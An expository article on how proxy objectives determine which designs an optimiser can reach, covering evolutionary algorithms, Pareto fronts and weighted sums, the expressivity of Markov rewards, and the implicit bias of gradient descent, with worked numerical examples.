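# How a proxy objective determines which solutions an optimiser can reach

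## What it means for a solution to be out of reach

Optimisation by search finds designs automatically. A program proposes a design, a scoring rule gives the design a number, and the program uses that number to decide what to propose next. Engineers use such programs to shape antennas and plan factory schedules, and developers use them to train neural networks. The program usually has only the score to guide it. If the score is a poor measure of what the user wants, the search will miss some good designs, and nothing in the output will show that they exist.

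The program is the optimiser, and the search space is the set of all designs it could in principle write down: every string of 20 bits, say, or every setting of the weights in a neural network. The objective is the score that the optimiser tries to raise or lower. In work on evolution its name is fitness, and in machine learning it is loss (if lower is better) or reward (if higher is). The true outcome is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. Often nobody can, or not cheaply enough to do it a million times, so the designer uses a proxy, which is an objective that stands in for the true outcome because a computer can calculate it. Biologists make the same substitution in the laboratory. Fitness in biology means reproductive success, but Parks, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, a review for cancer researchers, describe work that measures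 growth as a proxy for it. (Proxies tend to become worse guides once someone optimises for them, a tendency that goes by the name of Goodhart's law.)

The reachable set is the part of the search space that a given optimiser will find from a given start with a given objective. Everything else is out of reach. The most difficult part of this definition is the phrase "will find".

### How an optimiser uses a score

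The simplest evolutionary algorithm, the (1+1) EA, keeps one design at a time. Wegener (2000), in *On the Expected Runtime and the Success Probability of Evolutionary Algorithms*, describes it for designs that are strings of $n$ bits. The algorithm starts from a random string. At each step it copies the current string, flips each bit of the copy independently with probability $1/n$ (so one bit flips on average), and computes the copy's score. If the copy scores at least as high as the original, it replaces the original; otherwise the algorithm discards the copy. Larger versions keep a population and sometimes mix the bits of two parents, but in the version Wegener analyses the score is used only to decide which strings to keep. This decision depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change it.

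Gradient descent works on designs made of continuous numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. For each number, it computes a slope, which is how fast the loss would change if that number rose slightly. It then moves all the numbers a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The new design is $\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the current list of numbers, $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the list of slopes and $\eta$ is the step size. If the loss is $(\theta-3)^2$ and $\theta$ is currently 1, the slope is −4, and a step size of 0.1 takes $\theta$ to 1.4. Slopes describe only how the loss changes close to the current design. Where the loss is flat, every slope is zero and the design stays as it is. The number of wrong answers on a test is flat almost everywhere, because a tiny change to one weight rarely changes any answer, so developers train on a smooth loss instead. That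 loss is a proxy for the test score, whether or not the test measures the right thing.

Wegener calls the general setting black-box optimisation, where the choice of the next design can depend only on the earlier designs and their scores. Gradient descent also uses slopes, but they are slopes of the same objective. Both methods have access to the true outcome only through the score.

### The fitness landscape

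The usual picture of this comes from genetics. At the Sixth International Congress of Genetics in 1932, Sewall Wright described a terrain in which each point on the ground is a possible combination of genes, and its height is the fitness of an organism with that combination. *Adaptive multiscapes* recounts that he described a terrain because the session's speakers had to present their results without mathematics.

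*Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes* (Pigliucci, 2008) recounts Wright's calculation that, even with a low estimate of the number of genes, the possible gene combinations far outnumber the particles in the universe, so any real population occupies a minute part of the field. Natural selection easily carries a species up the nearest fitness peak, but higher peaks may lie on the far side of valleys, and Wright thought the problem of evolution was how a species could reach them. He proposed that a species splits into small local populations, that chance changes carry some of these off their peak, and that occasionally one comes under the influence of a new peak. Pigliucci notes that more than seventy years later, biologists had still not settled how likely this is.

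A landscape needs a set of designs, a height for each, and a rule for which designs are neighbours. The neighbour rule comes from the optimiser, and people tend to forget it. For Wright, two gene combinations were neighbours if they differed by one gene replacement. If each of $L$ genes has two variants, the $2^L$ combinations are the corners of an $L$-dimensional cube, and single mutations are its edges. Parks and colleagues call a peak accessible if some path along those edges leads to it with fitness rising at every step. On strongly rugged landscapes, they write, most of the very fit combinations are inaccessible when selection is strong, because every path to them temporarily lowers fitness.

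Pigliucci considers the landscape metaphor deeply flawed, partly because a flat map with hills on it cannot show which combinations are next to each other. Wright himself estimated that the true field would need about 9,000 dimensions. Two hills separated by a valley on the map may be joined by a level route through a dimension the map omits, so a sketch of two hills is weak evidence that a search will get stuck. A local peak can still be defined as a design with no better neighbour, and a program can check for that without a map.

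### Why "ever" needs a budget

If "out of reach" means that the optimiser will never find a design, then no design is out of reach for the (1+1) EA. Any bit can flip at any step, so the algorithm can always jump straight from the current string to any other. If the two strings differ in $d$ places, the probability of this jump is $(1/n)^d(1-1/n)^{n-d}$. This probability is smallest when all $n$ bits differ, where it equals $1/n^n$. The algorithm will therefore find any given design eventually, after at most $n^n$ steps on average.

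The wait can really be about that long. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2002), in *On the analysis of the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm*, are the standard reference for how long this algorithm takes, and the standard bad case has the name Trap. In Trap, a string scores better the more zeros it has, with a single exception: the string of all ones scores best of all. If $|x|$ stands for the number of ones in a string $x$ of $n$ bits, the scores in *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) come to

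$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 2n & \text{if } |x| = n \\ -|x| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With 20 bits, the all-ones string scores 40, the all-zeros string scores 0, and a string with a single one scores −1. The algorithm replaces ones with zeros until only zeros are left. From there, the score improves only if all $n$ bits flip at once, which takes $n^n$ tries on average. For $n = 20$, that is about $10^{26}$ tries, or roughly 3.3 billion years at a billion tries a second.

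Drawing strings at random would take $2^{20}$ tries on average, or about a million, which takes a thousandth of a second at the same speed. On this objective, following the score is much worse than having no guidance. *Merging variables* (2019) makes the same comparison between $n^n$ and $2^n$. Theorists designed Trap as a worst case, though, and the paper adds that the algorithm can still be surprisingly productive on practical tasks.

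So a definition of "out of reach" needs a time limit. The average waiting time can make a solution seem out of reach even when repeated short runs would probably find it. Suppose half of all runs find the best design within 1,000 steps and the other half get stuck on something like Trap. The average wait is extremely long, but ten independent runs of 1,000 steps each have a 99.9% chance of finding the design at least once. Wegener notes that the expected time can grow exponentially with $n$ while the chance of success within a modest number of steps stays reasonable, and that restarting the algorithm many times is then efficient.

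The better question is how likely the search is to find a design before the budget runs out. A design is within reach if the optimiser finds it within $T$ steps with probability at least $\alpha$. Shu (2026), in *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems*, writes the set of such designs as

$$\{x : \Pr(x_t = x \text{ for some } t \le T) \ge \alpha\}$$

where $x_t$ is the design at step $t$. Take Trap with $n = 20$, a search sitting at all zeros, and a budget of a trillion steps. The chance of finding the all-ones string is about one in $10^{14}$, so it is out of reach for any $\alpha$ that anyone would choose.

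Shu's formula counts a design as found as soon as the search visits it, but a user normally receives only the best-scoring design that the search visited. This makes no difference for a design with the top score, but a good design with a mediocre score can be visited and still not returned, because the search also visited one that scored higher. "Found" is therefore better read as "returned at the end".

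With $T$ and $\alpha$ fixed, reach still depends on the optimiser and the objective together. Kelley (2026), in *All Constant Mutation Rates for the (1+1) Evolutionary Algorithm*, proves that for any mutation rate between 0 and 1 there is an objective whose best rate is arbitrarily close to it, so no single rate is right for every objective. Higher rates can also make the best design harder to reach. Wegener describes an objective in which the score rises along a path to the best design, and a large region of second-best designs lies away from that path. At the usual rate of $1/n$, the algorithm very probably follows the path to its end. A variant that keeps cycling through higher rates is likely to land in the second-best region, and from there it can reach the single best design only by jumping directly to it.

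### Ten designs in a row

A small example shows how a search with a reasonable-looking score can miss a design. Ten designs are arranged in a row, and each one's neighbours are the designs directly beside it. At each step, the optimiser moves to the neighbour with the higher proxy score, but only if that score is strictly higher than the current design's. Otherwise the search stops.

| Design | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
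|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| A search from here ends at | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

Design 2 has neighbours with scores 0 and 1, so a search that starts there moves to the higher-scoring one, design 3, and then to 4 and 5. It stops at 5, which scores 3, because both neighbours score 2. A search that starts at design 6 can move to 5 (score 3) or 7 (score 4), so it goes to 7 and then to 8. A search that starts at design 0, 1 or 9 never moves, because none of these designs has a neighbour with a higher score.

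No run takes more than three moves, so any budget of three or more gives the same result. If the starting design is chosen uniformly at random, the search returns design 5 with probability 0.4, design 8 with probability 0.3, and designs 0, 1 and 9 with probability 0.1 each. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the reachable set is designs 5 and 8.

Now suppose the designer wants design 4, which the proxy ranks too low. Searches from three of the ten starting designs (2, 3 and 4) visit it, the same number as visit design 8, so the two are equally reachable if we count visits. But every search that gets to 4 moves on to 5, because 5 scores higher. (A run from design 3 that stopped after one move would return design 4, but only because its budget ran out.) A stronger optimiser wouldn't help, since one that checked all ten designs would return 8 or 9. Only a different score, or a different way of using it, would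 make 4 the answer.

A designer who wants design 9 may not get it, because designs 8 and 9 both score 5. A search that accepts only higher scores stops when it reaches 8, and it returns 9 only if it started there. The true outcomes of the two designs might differ a great deal, but the proxy doesn't measure that difference. An optimiser that accepts equal scores, such as the (1+1) EA, could drift back and forth between 8 and 9, and which one the user received would depend on the tie-breaking rule or on when the search stopped.

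Design 8 has a top score, so the ranking is fine if design 8 is the one the designer wants. However, a search that starts anywhere from 0 to 5 can't reach it, because the route passes through design 6, which scores 2, and the search will not step down from design 5, which scores 3. Researchers call it deception when following rising scores leads away from the best design. Changing the optimiser can fix this problem, but not the bad ranking of design 4. If the search could move two places at a time, it could go from 5 to 7 and then to 8.

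Searches from designs 0 and 1 fail earlier still, because every score within one step of them is 0 and the search has no signal to follow. Equal scores also cause the problem with 8 and 9, but there, at the top of the row, they force an arbitrary choice between two high-scoring designs instead of stopping the search from getting anywhere. An optimiser that accepted equal scores would soon wander from 0 or 1 to design 2 and start to climb, but on a flat stretch of a trillion designs the same wandering would amount to blind sampling.

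A design can also be out of reach for several of these reasons at once. A search that starts at design 0 doesn't reach design 8 because the scores around the start are flat. If it got past the flat part, it would stop at design 5 because of the dip. Fixing only the flat part would therefore improve the result, but the search would still not reach design 8.

A solution can also be out of reach because the climb to it takes too long, even though it rises all the way. The row is too short to show this. Wegener reports objectives in which every design except the best has a better neighbour, so there are no dips or false peaks, but the (1+1) EA still needs exponential time because the rising path is exponentially long. Theorists deliberately searched for these cases, and the remedy is a larger budget or longer steps along the path.

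In realistic search spaces, single designs matter less than groups of them. An excluded family is a group of designs that share some feature and all lie outside the reachable set because of the objective. In the row, a designer who ran the search from many starts might conclude that designs 2, 3 and 4 were no good, but the runs show only that each has a neighbour with a higher proxy score.

### Designs that the search space cannot express

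None of this applies to a design that the optimiser cannot represent. If the best design were number 10, or halfway between 3 and 4, a search over designs 0 to 9 could not find it with any score.

A word puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1879 illustrates the difference. The player turns one word into another by changing a single letter at a time, with a real word at each step: head, heal, teal, tell, tall, tail. *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution* treats the puzzle as a search space of the same kind as Wright's. The space contains all $26^4$, or 456,976, strings of four letters. The string "hqad" is in the space, but players can't use it because Carroll banned nonsense words. Lifting the ban would bring it within reach. The word "tails" is not in the space, so reaching it would require a space that includes five-letter strings, and no change to the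 rules about which strings count as good steps would be enough.

The practical test is to try to write the missing design in the optimiser's format. If that works, the objective may be the reason the search missed it, and the design's score can be computed and compared with the score of what the search returned. If it does not work, the representation has to change before the choice of objective can matter.

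## Good solutions that no setting of the objective ranks first

In the row of ten designs, the proxy ranked design 4 below its neighbour, and a designer who noticed this could have changed the score. Many objectives have settings for this purpose. For example, an engineer who cares about both strength and weight can optimise a weighted sum of the two scores and change the weighting if the result is too heavy. But some good designs don't rank first under any weighting, so even a perfect optimiser would miss them.

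Suppose there are three designs, each with two scores where higher is better. Design A scores 10 and 0, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 4 and 4. The designer may well want C, if a zero on either measure makes a design useless. C is also Pareto-optimal: no other design does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. If the first score has weight $w$ and the second has weight $1-w$, with $w$ between 0 and 1, the totals are

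$$A: 10w \qquad B: 10(1-w) \qquad C: 4w + 4(1-w) = 4$$

Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so A or B always scores at least 5, and C never ranks first. C comes last when $w$ is strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, where someone looking for a balanced design would probably start.

C ranks first under some other rules for combining the scores. If the objective is the lower of a design's two scores, C gets 4 and A and B get 0. If it is the sum of the scores' square roots, C gets 4 and A and B get about 3.2. Taking square roots can therefore put C first, but changing a measure from kilograms to grams can't, because that has the same effect as changing its weight. Lexicase selection, which compares designs on one measure at a time in random order, would still always choose A or B.

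### The shape of the Pareto front

The reason is visible on a graph with the first score on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. All points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its tilt. As the total rises, the line moves outwards, and the last design it touches wins. C lies below the straight segment from A to B, so whatever its tilt, the line reaches C before it reaches at least one of A and B. If C scored 6 and 6, it would lie above the segment and win for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

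The scores of all the Pareto-optimal designs make up the Pareto front. Weighted sums can reach the parts of the front that bulge outwards, but they skip the parts that bend inwards. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, state this exactly for measures that the designer wants to minimise. The front is convex if the region containing it and everything worse than some point on it also contains the straight segment between any two points of the region. Every Pareto-optimal design is then best, or tied for best, under some weights. Das and Dennis analysed the failure of weighted sums to reach the inward-bending parts in 1997, as well as a second drawback, that evenly spaced weights do not give evenly spaced designs.

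A weighted sum can miss almost the whole Pareto front. Emmerich and Deutz (2025), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, consider a rectangular field that should have a large area and a short fence. For any length of fence, the square encloses the most land, so every square is Pareto-optimal. With equal weights, the weighted sum to minimise for a square of side $t$ is $2t - t^2/2$. This rises from 0 to a peak of 2 at $t = 2$ and then falls without limit. Setting the slopes to zero therefore gives the 2-by-2 square, which is the worst square by this measure. If the land available limits the sides to 10, minimising the weighted sum gives either the full 10-by-10 field or no field, whatever the weights. A designer who instead fixes the area at 10 and minimises the fence gets a square with sides of about 3.16.

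Straight fronts cause a different problem. In *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms*, Zheng (2024) studies a straight front in OneMaxMin$_k$, a problem on strings of $n$ bits. The first score is the number of ones. The second is the number of ones among the first $n-k$ bits plus the number of zeros among the last $k$. A one among the first $n-k$ bits therefore raises both scores, while a one among the last $k$ raises the first score and lowers the second. A string is Pareto-optimal if its first $n-k$ bits are all ones, whatever the last $k$ are. If $i$ of the last $k$ bits in such a string are ones, its scores are $(n-k+i,\; n-i)$, so the front has $k+1$ points.

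The best string is all ones when $w$ is above 1/2 and has zeros in the last $k$ places when $w$ is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, the contributions of the last $k$ bits cancel out, so all $2^k$ Pareto-optimal strings tie. Zheng proves that if $k$ is greater than 2 and each choice of weights returns one string, even an infinite set of weights reaches at most three of the $k+1$ points.

This exclusion is weaker than C's. C loses under every weighting, so repeated runs would never find it, but repeated runs at $w = 1/2$ could return different strings and eventually cover more of the front. Zheng acknowledges this possibility but considers it impractical, because a user would not know in advance which weight to repeat or how often.

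### Thresholds instead of weights

The epsilon-constraint method optimises one measure and sets a threshold for each of the others. For example, maximising the first score among designs that score at least 4 on the second returns C, because A fails the threshold and B scores 0 on the first. Fixing the area of the field worked the same way. Every Pareto-optimal design is a winner when the thresholds are set to its own scores.

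The designer has to choose the thresholds before seeing the front. If a threshold is too strict, no design meets it, and if it is too loose, it has no effect. Covering the front of OneMaxMin$_k$ takes $k+1$ different thresholds. Many optimisers also can't handle a threshold directly, so users subtract a penalty of $r$ times the shortfall. Suppose the threshold on the second score is a whole number and the current solution exactly meets it. Changing one more of the last $k$ bits to a one then gains a point on the first score and adds $r$ to the penalty. With $r = 1$ these cancel and the solutions tie again, so $r$ has to be above 1. With a threshold of 5.5, the first step below it (from 6 to 5) falls short by only half a point, so $r$ has to be above 2. Zheng proves that several evolutionary algorithms that work with both scores separately cover the whole front without thresholds or penalties,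 as long as their populations are large enough.

The Pascoletti-Serafini method replaces the weights with a starting point $a$ and a direction $r$ (here a list of positive numbers, one for each measure). For costs $f_1, \dots, f_m$ that should be low, it solves

$$\min_{x,\,t}\; t \quad \text{such that} \quad f_i(x) \le a_i + t\,r_i \text{ for every } i$$

As $t$ grows, the limits on all the costs loosen together, and the method returns the first design that fits. To apply it to A, B and C, let each cost be 10 minus the score, so that A has costs (0, 10), B has (10, 0) and C has (6, 6). From $a = (0,0)$ in the direction $r = (1,1)$, C fits at $t = 6$ and A and B fit at $t = 10$, so the method returns C. With these settings, the method maximises the lower of the two scores. Other starting points reach other parts of the front, including the parts that bend inwards. Even a badly chosen starting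 point gives a design that no other design beats on every measure at once.

### A comparison on structural designs

De Weer and colleagues tested all three methods on topology optimisation, in which a program decides where to put material within a given outline. Most of their examples are cantilevers, which are beams fixed at one end. The main one uses a grid of 400 by 200 squares that the program can fill or leave empty. They measured volume, compliance (the opposite of stiffness), maximum stress and dynamic compliance, which describes the response to a vibrating load. They traded these off two at a time, and in one set of runs they traded compliance under a vertical load against compliance under a horizontal one.

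Earlier work on such problems often reported smooth, convex fronts. De Weer and colleagues found fronts with kinks, inward bends and apparent gaps, which they explain using a simple frame that can have eight, four or two bars. Within each layout, using less material makes the bars thinner and the frame less stiff, which gives a smooth curve. The bars have a minimum thickness, and once all the bars in a layout reach it, the layout can't get any lighter and its curve ends. As the volume falls, the best layout changes from eight bars to four at a volume of about 0.07, and from four to two at about 0.055, with a jump in stiffness each time. If the joints can move too, the bars can also get shorter, and the curves continue until they cross. The front is then unbroken but has an inward-bending kink at each crossing. Without the minimum thickness, the eight-bar layout would be best throughout and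 the front would be convex. The minimum thickness therefore affects which designs a weighted sum can find, even though it is not part of either score.

A front can also bend inwards within a single layout. In the trade-off between compliance and stress for an L-shaped piece, designs with three holes were best or nearly best along the whole front. The front bent inwards where the bars separated from the high-stress inner corner, and the weighted sums left a large gap there.

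To compare the methods, the team measured the area of the region of score pairs that at least one of the returned designs equals or beats. (The epsilon-constraint method has two results, because either measure can be the one with the threshold.)

| Trade-off | Weighted sum | Epsilon-constraint | Pascoletti-Serafini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume and compliance | 0.4629 | 0.4644, 0.4652 | 0.4681 |
| Compliance and maximum stress | 0.1428 | 0.1448, 0.1463 | 0.1474 |

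The best and worst methods differ by only about 1% and 3%. But a missing stretch of the front reduces the area only slightly if there are good designs on either side of it, so these numbers understate the loss to someone who wanted a design from the gap. Weighted sums came first in the trade-off between static and dynamic compliance, and De Weer and colleagues could not tell which factor contributed most to that result.

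Some of the gaps came from the optimiser rather than the weights. It followed slopes and could settle on a local optimum, so a slight change in the weights sometimes led to a different layout and left a gap in the results. In the stress example, weighted sums returned several two-hole designs that other designs beat on both measures, which can't happen if both weights are positive and the optimiser finds the true minimum. The evidence that weights exclude designs therefore comes mainly from the theorem, and the experiments show that realistic problems can have fronts of the shape that causes this exclusion.

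### Rewards as weighted sums

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Its rule for choosing actions, called its policy, is the design here. The standard kind of reward, a Markov reward, depends only on the latest step, for example on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximise the expected total reward, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1.

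This total is a weighted sum too. For a policy $\pi$, let $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted in the same way. These numbers are the policy's state-action visitation. If $p_t$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$, then $\rho_\pi(s,a) = p_0 + \gamma p_1 + \gamma^2 p_2 + \dots$, and the value of the policy under the rewards $R(s,a)$ is

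$$V_\pi = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,\rho_\pi(s,a)$$

Here the visitation numbers are the measures and the rewards are their weights, which may now be negative. Changing the reward function changes only the weights, so the geometry of A, B and C applies again.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use this setting in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* to find tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their simplest example has two states and two actions, and the agent should take different actions in the two states. Suppose the states are two rooms, and the agent moves to the other room at every step whatever it does. In each room, it can press a button or wait. The policies "press only in room 1" and "press only in room 2" are acceptable, but "always press" and "never press" are not.

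Each room has one reward for pressing and one for waiting. The two acceptable policies, taken together, collect all four of these rewards, each multiplied by the visits to its room. So do the two unacceptable ones, and therefore

$$V_{\text{room 1 only}} + V_{\text{room 2 only}} = V_{\text{always}} + V_{\text{never}}$$

The two acceptable policies have the same total value as the two unacceptable ones, so they can't both be worth more than both unacceptable ones. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes both unacceptable ones optimal.

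*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a designer who needs only one acceptable policy can always find a reward that makes it the only optimal one, provided the policy picks a fixed action in each state. For example, a reward for pressing in room 1 and waiting in room 2 does this for the first policy. Skalse and Abate consider this too weak a test, because in complex environments training rarely finds the best policy. A useful reward also has to correctly rank the imperfect policies that training might produce, and for many tasks no Markovian reward does so.

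A policy that chooses at random can be impossible to rank first on its own, even when it is the only policy the objective needs to pick out. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who can predict the next move will win, so a player may want to choose each move a third of the time. If each move has a fixed reward, the value of this mixed policy is the average of the three rewards. That average is below the highest reward unless all three are equal, in which case every policy ties. No fixed rewards therefore make the even mixture the only winner, although it is the best policy for a player who scores each policy by its result against the opponent that does best against it.

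Another of Abel and colleagues' examples is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. The agent may pick any of the four directions but must stick to it. Suppose the agent might start on any square. If "always right" and "always up" are both optimal, then right and up are equally good moves on every square, so a policy that goes right on some squares and up on others is also optimal. The reward can't rule out this mixed policy because it depends only on position and action, not on which way the agent moved before.

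Because these examples might look contrived, Abel and colleagues also tested randomly chosen tasks. In each experimental setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and checked whether some reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward. Failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. A linear program can do this check efficiently, either finding a suitable reward or proving that none exists, but it requires a complete description of the environment.

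That requirement matters because a reward that works in one environment may fail in another. Abel and colleagues prove that even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that suits them all. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that should always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it does. In a known environment, the designer can list the states from which return is possible and penalise the rest. But that list differs between environments, so no ordinary reward expresses the instruction in all of them.

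### Several rewards with thresholds

Thresholds can replace weights here, as they can for structural designs. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives an agent several rewards and accepts a policy if its value under each one reaches a minimum. In the two-room task with $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose each press earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second, and the minimums are 2 and −8. A policy then passes if its discounted number of presses is between 2 and 8. Pressing only in room 1 (about 5.3) and pressing only in room 2 (about 4.7) both pass, while never pressing (0) and always pressing (10) fail.

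Miura states general conditions by treating each policy's visitation numbers as a point. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. A single reward with a single threshold can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones exactly when the convex hulls of the two groups do not overlap. They overlap in the two-room task because both pairs of policies have the same midpoint. Several rewards, each with its own threshold, can separate the groups exactly when no unacceptable policy lies in the convex hull of the acceptable ones. This takes at most one reward per unacceptable policy. If every policy picks a fixed action in each state, several rewards can separate the groups unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have identical visitation numbers.

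However, the repair can also admit unacceptable policies. An agent that tosses a coin in each room averages 5 presses, so it meets both thresholds, but half the time it takes the same action in two successive rooms. Its visitation numbers are the average of those of the two acceptable policies, and thresholds on expected totals can never exclude such an average. The repair therefore works only if the policies are deterministic or averages are acceptable.

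### When averaging is acceptable

One objection to the first example is that the weighted sum was right to reject C. A designer who used A half the time and B half the time would average 5 on each measure, which beats C on both.

The objection succeeds if the designer can use both designs and only the totals matter, so that a good result in one use makes up for a bad result in another. Suppose A and B are two ways to run a factory, one making 10 tonnes of paint a day and the other 10 tonnes of varnish. Alternating them daily averages 5 tonnes of each, which is better than a mixed process that makes 4 tonnes of each, unless switching is expensive or customers can't wait a day. But a town that needs one bridge can't alternate between a stiff one and a light one. And if A and B are car bodies, one safe in frontal crashes and the other in side crashes, selling equal numbers of each leaves every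 driver poorly protected in one kind of crash.

The same question arises when outcomes are random. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that always earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious designer might prefer the first. Economists model such caution by applying a curve to the total that makes each extra unit count for less, as the square root did for C. Skalse and Abate prove that for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward reproduces such a curve across all possible sequences of states and actions. In that case, a Markov reward can only reproduce multiplying the total by a constant and adding a constant.

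### Adding memory to the state

A more serious objection is that some of the reward examples depend on the agent having no memory. If the state in the two-room task includes the agent's previous action, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent does the opposite of what it did last time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, both acceptable policies get a return of 9, "always press" and "never press" get 0, and the coin-tosser gets 4.5 on average. Adding the agent's last move to the state fixes the same-direction task in the same way.

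*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines which goals a Markov reward can express. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising an expected total reward. The paper describes a goal as a ranking of histories and of lotteries over histories, where a history is everything that happens in a run. If the ranking satisfies four standard axioms of rational choice, it can be reproduced by assigning a number to each whole history. A Markov reward can reproduce it only if the ranking also satisfies a fifth axiom. Roughly, putting the same first step in front of two histories must not change which is better, and it may only shrink the difference between them by a discount factor. The two-room task breaks this axiom because whether the agent should press in room 2 depends on what it did in room 1, but adding that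 earlier action to the state removes the problem.

Remembering one action only doubles the number of states in the two-room task, but a reward that depended on the last 20 actions would require distinguishing $2^{20}$ sequences, or about a million. Bowling and colleagues note that a limited agent or observer might be unable to compute a reward based on the complete history.

Memory also can't help with goals that break the other four axioms. One of these, independence, requires that if one option is at least as good as another, it stays so when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportions. Bowling and colleagues point out that thresholds on averages can violate this. Suppose a policy should earn as much as possible while keeping its average safety score at or above 0. Option P earns 5 with a safety score of 0, and option Q earns 10 with a safety score of −1, so P is better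 because Q isn't allowed. If each is mixed half and half with an option that earns 0 and has a safety score of 1, both mixtures meet the requirement. The mixture with Q earns 5 and the one with P earns 2.5, so the preference reverses.

For A, B and C, whether memory helps depends on what the designer means by a balanced result. If every run has to do well on both measures, the state can keep a running total for each measure, and the agent can receive the lower total as its reward at the end of the run. A, B and a coin toss between them then each earn 0, and C earns 4. If only the averages across runs have to be balanced, the coin toss scores 5 and ranks above C. No reward reproduces this second ranking, even with a complete memory of each run. The ranking treats A and B as equally good, so any expected reward that matched it would give the coin toss the same value as either one, but the ranking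 puts the coin toss above both.

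## Solutions that score the same, and which of them the optimiser picks

In the row of ten designs, designs 8 and 9 both scored 5, and which one the user received depended on where the search started and how it handled equal scores. Ties like this are normal in machine learning. A network with more weights than training examples can often fit the examples in infinitely many ways, all with the same loss, so something other than the loss determines which solution training returns.

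### A line of perfect fits

Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and has one training example, with inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$ and target 5. The squared error is $(w_1 + 2w_2 - 5)^2$, so every pair of weights on the line $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ gives zero error, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2).

If $e$ stands for $w_1 + 2w_2 - 5$, the slopes are $2e$ for the first weight and $4e$ for the second. The second is always twice the first, so every step of gradient descent points along (1, 2). A search that starts at (0, 0) can therefore visit only points of the form $(t, 2t)$, and the only one of these that fits is (1, 2). Both slopes are zero there, so the search stops. It can't reach (5, 0), which fits equally well, whatever the step size and however many steps it takes.

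The same thing happens with more weights. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, note that when many sets of weights fit the data perfectly under squared error, gradient descent from the origin converges to the set closest to the origin. Here (1, 2) is about 2.24 away and (5, 0) is 5 away. The loss does not include distance from the origin, so this is an implicit bias, a tendency that comes from the optimiser rather than the objective.

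Starting from (4, −2) gives a different result, because the first step points straight at (5, 0). But training usually starts from small random weights. If each starting weight comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the search ends close to (1, 2), and (5, 0) is about 45 standard deviations from that point.

Changing the optimiser also changes the result. Coordinate descent adjusts only the weight with the steepest slope, which is always the second weight here. Adam, a variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's recent average slope by the typical size of its recent slopes. That cancels the factor of two, so both weights move by equal amounts, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

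| Optimiser, starting at (0, 0) | Perfect fit it reaches | Prediction for inputs 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | 0 |
| Adam | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |

The weights (5, 0) would predict 5 for the new inputs. All four models fit the training example perfectly, but the training data doesn't determine which prediction is right.

Even the choice of units affects which solution gradient descent finds. If the second input were recorded in units twice as large, its value would be 1 instead of 2, and gradient descent would end at (2.5, 2.5). In the old units that is (2.5, 1.25), a different perfect fit. The change of units alters the path gradient descent takes, although the objective is the same function of the predictions in both cases.

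### Classifiers that make no errors

Classification produces another kind of tie. Suppose a model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total is positive and "no" if it is negative. If some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, the data are called separable, and usually many other settings classify every example correctly too.

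Developers often train such models on the logistic loss. For one example, this is $\log(1 + e^{-u})$, where $u$ is the model's total, with its sign flipped if the right answer is "no". A positive $u$ means the model is correct, and a larger $u$ gives a lower loss. Doubling all the weights of a perfect classifier doubles every $u$, which lowers the loss without changing any answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the tied solutions for squared error all have finite weights, whereas no finite weights minimise the logistic loss on separable data. The weights keep growing, and the direction in which they grow determines the model's answers.

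Soudry and colleagues prove that, from any starting point, this direction is that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This happens because each example pulls on the weights with a force of roughly $e^{-u}$ once $u$ is large. If two examples have $u = 1$ and $u = 2$, then after the weights grow tenfold they have $u = 10$ and $u = 20$, and the first pulls about 22,000 times as hard as the second. Eventually almost all the pull comes from the examples nearest the boundary, which moves the boundary away from them.

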